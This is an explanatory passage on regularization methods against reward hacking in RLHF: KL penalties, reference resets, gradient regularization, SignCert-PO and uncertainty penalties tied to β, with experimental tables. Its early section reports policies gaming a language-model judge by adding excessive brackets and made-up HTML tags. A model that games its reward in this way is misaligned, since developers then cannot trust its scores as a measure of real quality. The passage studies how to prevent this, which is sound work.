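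An experiment by Ackermann and colleagues shows how much the source of the reward matters. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The reward for correctness came either from a rule that checked the answer or from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that could see the correct answer and gave scores from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

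| Reward and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

When the rule scored outputs, the penalty lowered accuracy or made almost no difference. When the judge scored them, the larger model was useful with the penalty but ruined without it. The researchers saw policies trained on the judge's scores without regularization earn high scores by adding excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags. The success of recipes with checkable rewards is therefore weak evidence for setting β to zero when the reward is a learned model.

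In agent training, the policy that generates responses can also drift from the policy being trained, because the two may run on slightly different software or the policy may be updated during a long task. Lambert reports that in his group's recipe for terminal agents, instability increased after 10 turns and was absent below 5. Newer methods ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two policies. These methods limit the distance from a recent policy, so they do not replace a penalty that keeps the policy near responses the reward model can score reliably.

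### Reference resets

A developer can also loosen the penalty with a reference reset, in which the current policy becomes the new reference policy and training continues with the same β.

With exact optimization, regularly resetting the reference policy to the current policy is equivalent to lowering β in steps. The first round multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), up to normalization, and the second round multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again. After i rounds the total factor is exp(i·r/β), the same as optimizing once from the original reference with a coefficient of β/i.

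In practice, Ackermann and colleagues found a large difference. They trained Pythia and Qwen 2.5 models to summarize Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to supply the preference labels and evaluate the results. The table gives win rates against the reference summaries in the dataset.

| Policy | Before training | Fixed β | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
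| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, lowering β did not match the resets at any strength tested. The equivalence between resets and a smaller β therefore did not hold in real training, and a β schedule based on it would probably have missed most of the resets' gain.

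Their explanation is that after each reset, the policy's gradient became large and the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward had leveled off, the gradient shrank and the proxy reward model became more accurate on the policy's current responses. The next round then started with a more reliable reward model, although nobody had retrained it. This improvement requires training well past the point where the reward stops rising, so resets need many more training steps.

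Resets do not always outperform an ordinary KL penalty. On general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, resets won 27.1% of comparisons with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 49.2% with a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 27.6% and 52.8% for the ordinary penalty. Resets also did not consistently improve DPO. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that this is because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid.

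### Gradient regularization

Gradient regularization tries to produce the same effect directly. The policy maximizes

E[proxy reward] − γ·‖∇J‖²,

where ∇J is the gradient of the expected proxy reward with respect to the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength. This steers training toward flat regions, where a small change to the policy barely changes its score. No term measures distance from the reference policy.

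The argument for flatness is that similar responses should have similar true rewards. If the proxy scores two nearly identical responses very differently, at least one of the scores must be wrong. A policy on a sharp peak of the proxy reward produces many such pairs. Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this argument for continuous actions with Gaussian noise, a setting that is only analogous to text generation.

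To estimate the extra term, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again. Both computations use the same responses, so the estimate adds little time to each step. In one mathematics experiment, generating responses took 7.4 seconds per step, and regularization lengthened the policy update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

On AlpacaFarm, gradient regularization achieved win rates of 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% for the three model sizes, higher than with resets or the KL penalty. On the mathematics problems with a language-model judge, its accuracy was 41.0% and 67.8%, compared with 24.2% and 55.5% for the KL penalty. It also did best with the rule-based reward, reaching 56.2% and 75.7%.

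Gradient regularization doesn't correct a proxy that is wrong over a wide, flat region. For example, a reward model that adds a small bonus for every extra sentence creates no sharp peak, so the method doesn't discourage long answers. The developer also has to choose γ, which Ackermann and colleagues did by a search for each model size.

### Weighting responses by reliability

The KL penalty doesn't account for whether the reward model's score is reliable. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes SignCert-PO, which does so for each response.

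In GRPO and its variants, the advantage A of a response is its score minus the average score of the group sampled for the same prompt. Training raises the response's probability if A is positive and lowers it if A is negative, so an error in the sign of A pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

The last layer of a typical reward model computes a weighted sum of numbers, or features, that describe the response. If h is the list of features for one response and h̄ is the group's average, the smallest change to the weights that would flip the sign of A has length

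Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error to guard against. Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 2, but their features are at distances of 4 and 20 from the average. Dividing advantage by distance gives Δ values of 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first advantage shrinks to 1.2 and the second becomes −2, so training lowers the second response's probability even though the reward model scored both equally. In each batch, the algorithm sets ε so that the advantages of a chosen fraction of responses change sign. One set of experiments used 40%.

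The usual way of guarding against the worst error penalizes reliable and unreliable scores alike. Ono and colleagues prove that if the same change to the weights must apply to all responses, the resulting correction is a single direction shared by every response.

They tested the method on Reddit summaries and AlpacaFarm, with a gold reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. The table gives win rates against human-written responses. "Best alternative" is the highest result among three other methods for preventing reward hacking.

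| Task and policy | Before training | GRPO variant with KL penalty | Best alternative | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1 billion | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5 billion | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8 billion | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3 billion | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5 billion | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
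| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3 billion | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO was best in five of the six settings and took almost no extra time per step. With the small Pythia model, the ordinary method's gold reward peaked at a divergence of about 100 nats and then fell. Even that peak was below SignCert-PO's final gold reward, so stopping the ordinary method at its peak would not have closed the gap.

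However, the size of that gap may partly reflect the choice of β. Ono and colleagues compared only coefficients of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, and a stronger penalty might have helped the ordinary method. Ackermann and colleagues used the same kind of model and the same task and gold reward model, and reported 62.2% for a tuned fixed β, slightly better than SignCert-PO's 60.0%. The two experiments differ in their details, but the comparison suggests that a well-chosen β can sometimes do as well as a more selective method.

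SignCert-PO doesn't remove the need for β. At β = 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. At the two larger values, SignCert-PO did better than the ordinary method with the same β. A score that is hard to flip can still be wrong. Scores for responses with larger Δ agreed more often with the gold model, but a reward model that has firmly learned to favor long answers could give those answers large values of Δ.

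### Tying an uncertainty penalty to β

Another way to treat scores differently is to subtract an uncertainty penalty from each one. Coste and colleagues did this with a variance penalty for ensembles of reward models, but it adds a second coefficient. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes calculating that coefficient from β.

They treat the score of a response as a probability distribution, for instance the spread of scores in an ensemble. An imaginary adversary may shift this distribution toward lower scores but pays β for each nat of KL divergence from the original. The worst case is an effective reward of

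−β·ln E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average is over the possible scores r. If these have a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², the formula becomes μ − s²/(2β).

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44.

| β | Exact effective reward | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
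| 0.1 | −0.84 | −5.8 |

As β decreases, the exact formula moves from the mean toward the lowest score, so it includes two of Coste and colleagues' other rules, the mean and the minimum, as limiting cases. The normal approximation can fall far below every score in the ensemble, which is a serious problem at the small coefficients developers use. At β = 0.05, the approximation multiplies the variance by 10.

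Unlike the KL penalty alone, this correction can distinguish an error from a real advantage. In the four-response example, suppose the scores for A, B and C are certain, but D's score of 4 has a standard deviation of 2. At β = 0.5, D's effective reward is zero. The tilted policy then produces D less than 0.1% of the time, and the policy's true reward is 1.75 instead of −1.55. Lowering β further moves the policy toward C, the best response, so it no longer causes overoptimization.

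The result depends on the uncertainty estimate. The correction misses errors that all the reward models share, and if D's score of 4 is accurate, the policy gives up the best response. Hahami and colleagues stress that the estimates must be well calibrated and note that a variance estimated from only five models has a typical error of about 71%. In Ono and colleagues' experiments, a variance penalty with three small reward models won only 6.1% of comparisons with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, which was worse than no training.

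The proposal is purely theoretical so far. It links the two coefficients as a convenient default, but Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that how cautious to be about the reward and how far the policy may move from π₀ are separate choices, which need not share a coefficient. Even with the link, the developer has to choose β.
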